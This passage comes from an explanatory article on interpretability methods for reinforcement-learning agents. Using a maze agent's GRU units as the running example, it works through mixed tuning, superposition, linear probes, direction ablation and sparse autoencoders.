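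| Agent's position | $a_1, a_2$ without the wall | Sum | $a_1, a_2$ with the wall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Right | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |

The sum of the two activations always equals $c$, so it shows whether the wall is present. Either unit alone is a poor guide because activations of 0 and 0.5 are equally common with and without the wall. Only −0.5, which occurs without the wall, and 1, which occurs with it, are unambiguous. If all six situations are equally likely, the best guess from one unit is right 67 per cent of the time. The difference, $a_1 - a_2 = 2n$, gives the agent's position whether or not the wall is present.

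Both units have mixed tuning, like most of the units in Lan and colleagues' agents, so neither is a landmark unit or a place unit. Ablation could still detect them. If the next layer detects the wall when the sum is above 0.5, holding $a_1$ at its mean of 0.25 causes mistakes in two of the six situations. When the agent is on the left, it detects a wall that isn't there, and when it is on the right, it misses a real one. Testing only from the middle would show no effect.

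In this example, two units carry two pieces of information. A network can also store more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a survey mostly of language models, explains that superposition makes units polysemantic, meaning that a single unit responds to several apparently unrelated things.

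Three features can share two units if each feature produces a different combination of activations:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad v_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

These are arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. A later unit can detect feature 1 by using $v_1$ as its weights. Its input is 1 when feature 1 occurs alone and −0.5 when either of the others occurs alone. If features 1 and 2 occur together, its input is 0.5, so a threshold of 0.25 still works. But if all three occur together, the arrows cancel and both activations are zero, as if no feature were present. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. The first unit responds to all three features, so no single label describes it.

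### The intended route in the shortcut maze

In well-trained agents, the joint activity of the GRU layer often fell into separate clusters for the two routes. Liu and Borisyuk found these clusters by reducing the 64 activations at each step to two numbers with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points close together. They then sorted the points into four groups without using the agent's position.

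The separation they then measured rose steadily through training, while the average landmark score dipped and recovered. In agents trained with $p = 0.8$, the separation kept rising after shortcut use had levelled off at about 90 per cent. It also grew when every network received the same prescribed observations, so changes in behaviour probably do not fully explain the increase.

Liu and Borisyuk conclude that the population of units, rather than individual units, encodes the planned route. The evidence that joint activity differs between routes is good, but they did not measure how well single units predict the route. A few units might predict it almost as well as the whole layer. They also found that landmark-sensitive units separated the routes better than the other units did, which suggests that information about the route is not spread evenly across the layer.

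Similar caution applies to their clusters of spatial maps. They note that individual maps are often noisy while the cluster averages are clear, and suggest that a network could transmit the clear pattern by combining many noisy units. This is possible, but each average pools units from different agents and stages of training, so no layer in any one agent receives it as input.

Comparing decoders would directly test whether information about the route is spread across units. The investigator trains one decoder to predict the route from all 64 activations, and a separate decoder for each single activation, using 25 of the starting positions for training and the other 25 for testing. If the full decoder is right 95 per cent of the time and the best single unit 60 per cent, the information is spread across units. If the best single unit reaches 93 per cent, calling it a population code adds little.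 Another decoder should receive only the agent's position and heading, because these may predict the route without the activations.

### Probes and directions

The usual decoder is a linear probe. It takes a weighted sum of the layer's activations $h$ and converts it into a probability, for example that the passage is closed:

$$P(\text{closed}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space. In the two-unit example, the best direction is $(1, 1)$, which gives both units equal weight.

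A probe can find information that no single unit carries, but it shows only that the information is present in the activations. Joshi and colleagues classify a probe's result as an association, which alone can't support a claim about what changing the activations would do. They also cite a study of language models in which a probe was accurate, but altering the activations along its direction did not reliably change behaviour.

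In the corridor of doors, for example, a probe that reads only unit A, one that reads only unit B and one that averages the two all detect the lamp with 100 per cent accuracy. But the policy uses only A, and training a probe doesn't reveal that.

The causal test for a direction works much like the ablation of a unit. Let $u$ be the probe's weights scaled to length 1, and let $m$ be the average of $u \cdot h$. Ablating the direction replaces the activations with

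$$h' = h - (u \cdot h - m)\,u.$$

In the two-unit example, an agent on the left has activations of $(-0.5, 0.5)$ without the wall and $(0, 1)$ with it. After the ablation, both become $(-0.25, 0.75)$, so the activations no longer show whether the wall is present. The first activation minus the second is still −1, so they still encode the agent's position. Silencing either unit would remove part of both signals. The controls are the same as for units, except that the investigator removes other directions that have an equally large effect on the next layer.

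Experiments on reinforcement-learning agents show why this step is necessary. The 2026 study of a simulated drone used probes to recover information that was no longer in the drone's view. This shows that the drone's memory held the information, but not that the drone used it. In their 2025 Sokoban experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues used probes to edit the agent's memory. These edits usually worked for the boxes' future moves but seldom for the agent's own. For the agent's moves, editing individual channels succeeded more than twice as often in the same test.

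A direction can also matter more to behaviour than its share of the layer's variance suggests. The pattern that Hawes and Nolan held at zero in their 2026 track-running agent explained very little of the variance, but removing it left the agent hardly able to perform without cues. Choosing directions by the variance they explain could therefore miss some that are important for behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoders

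A probe can find only what the investigator has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders search for features without labels. In its usual form, a sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero at any moment, then reconstructs the activations from that list:

$$f = \max(0,\ W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

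Training adjusts a sparse autoencoder's weights to minimise $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$, where $h$ is the vector of original activations, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction and $f_j$ are the features. The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. An investigator could use a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the maze agent's 64 activations as 512 features, some of which might separate signals that overlap in the original units.

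Joshi and colleagues argue that a good reconstruction shows that one sparse description fits the data, not that it is the only one. People or programs often label features by describing when they are active, but the same paper cites evidence that such labels can score well even on random structure. Data also can't separate two things that always change together. In the original shortcut maze, the pink wall and the closed passage always occur together, so nothing in the data would lead an autoencoder to give colour and passage separate features. Recordings from the two-by-two design, which sets colour and passage independently, could allow it to separate them.

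An autoencoder's features need ablation and substitution tests too. To silence feature $j$, the investigator subtracts its part of the reconstruction, $f_j$ times column $j$ of $W_d$, from the layer's activations $h$. The rest of $h$ is left untouched because the reconstruction is never perfect, and replacing $h$ with it can change behaviour even when no feature is removed. For example, an agent might take an open shortcut in 96 per cent of episodes with its real activations, in 85 per cent when the reconstruction replaces them, and in 80 per cent when the feature is also missing from the reconstruction. The feature then accounts for 5 percentage points of the 16-point fall, and reconstruction error accounts for the other 11.

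### Why units can still be natural parts

If a network only took weighted sums, there would be no reason to prefer single units to other directions in a layer's activation space. Rotating the layer's activations and reversing the rotation in the next layer's weights would give an equally good description of the same network. Nonlinear functions make individual units special because they act on each unit separately.

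Rotated directions are not interchangeable with the original rectified linear units, because rotating the inputs before rectification gives a different result from rotating the outputs afterwards. For example, two units with inputs $(1, -1)$ have outputs $(1, 0)$. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees gives $(1.41, 0)$, which rectification leaves unchanged, whereas rotating the original outputs by the same angle gives $(0.71, 0.71)$.

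In the maze agent's GRU, each unit also has its own update gate, which controls how quickly its activation changes. Suppose two units both start at 1, their gates stay at 0.1 and 0.9, and their candidate values are 0. After ten steps, the first has fallen to 0.35 and the second to almost 0, so a direction that combines them has no single rate of decay. Separate gates therefore favour storing lasting information in particular units, although they don't force the network to do so.

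Convolution gives channels a similar status, because a channel applies the same weights at every position in an image. A channel that detects cheese in one corner of a maze will respond to the same pattern elsewhere, so its grid of activations can map where that pattern appears. In the experiments on maze-solving, Sokoban and CoinRun agents, researchers used descriptions of individual channels to predict how an edit would change behaviour, and the edits often worked. But most of those descriptions needed several channels, and other parts of the network often carried the same information.

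The maze agent has no convolutional layers, and the actor takes weighted sums of the GRU's units, which can combine them in any proportion. An investigator can compare a single unit with a direction by ablating the best unit and then the probe's direction in the same episodes. If shortcut use falls by 40 percentage points without the unit and by 45 without the direction, the unit is a good description of how the agent uses the wall. If it falls by 5 points without the unit and by 45 without the direction, looking for a landmark unit would have missed most of the effect.
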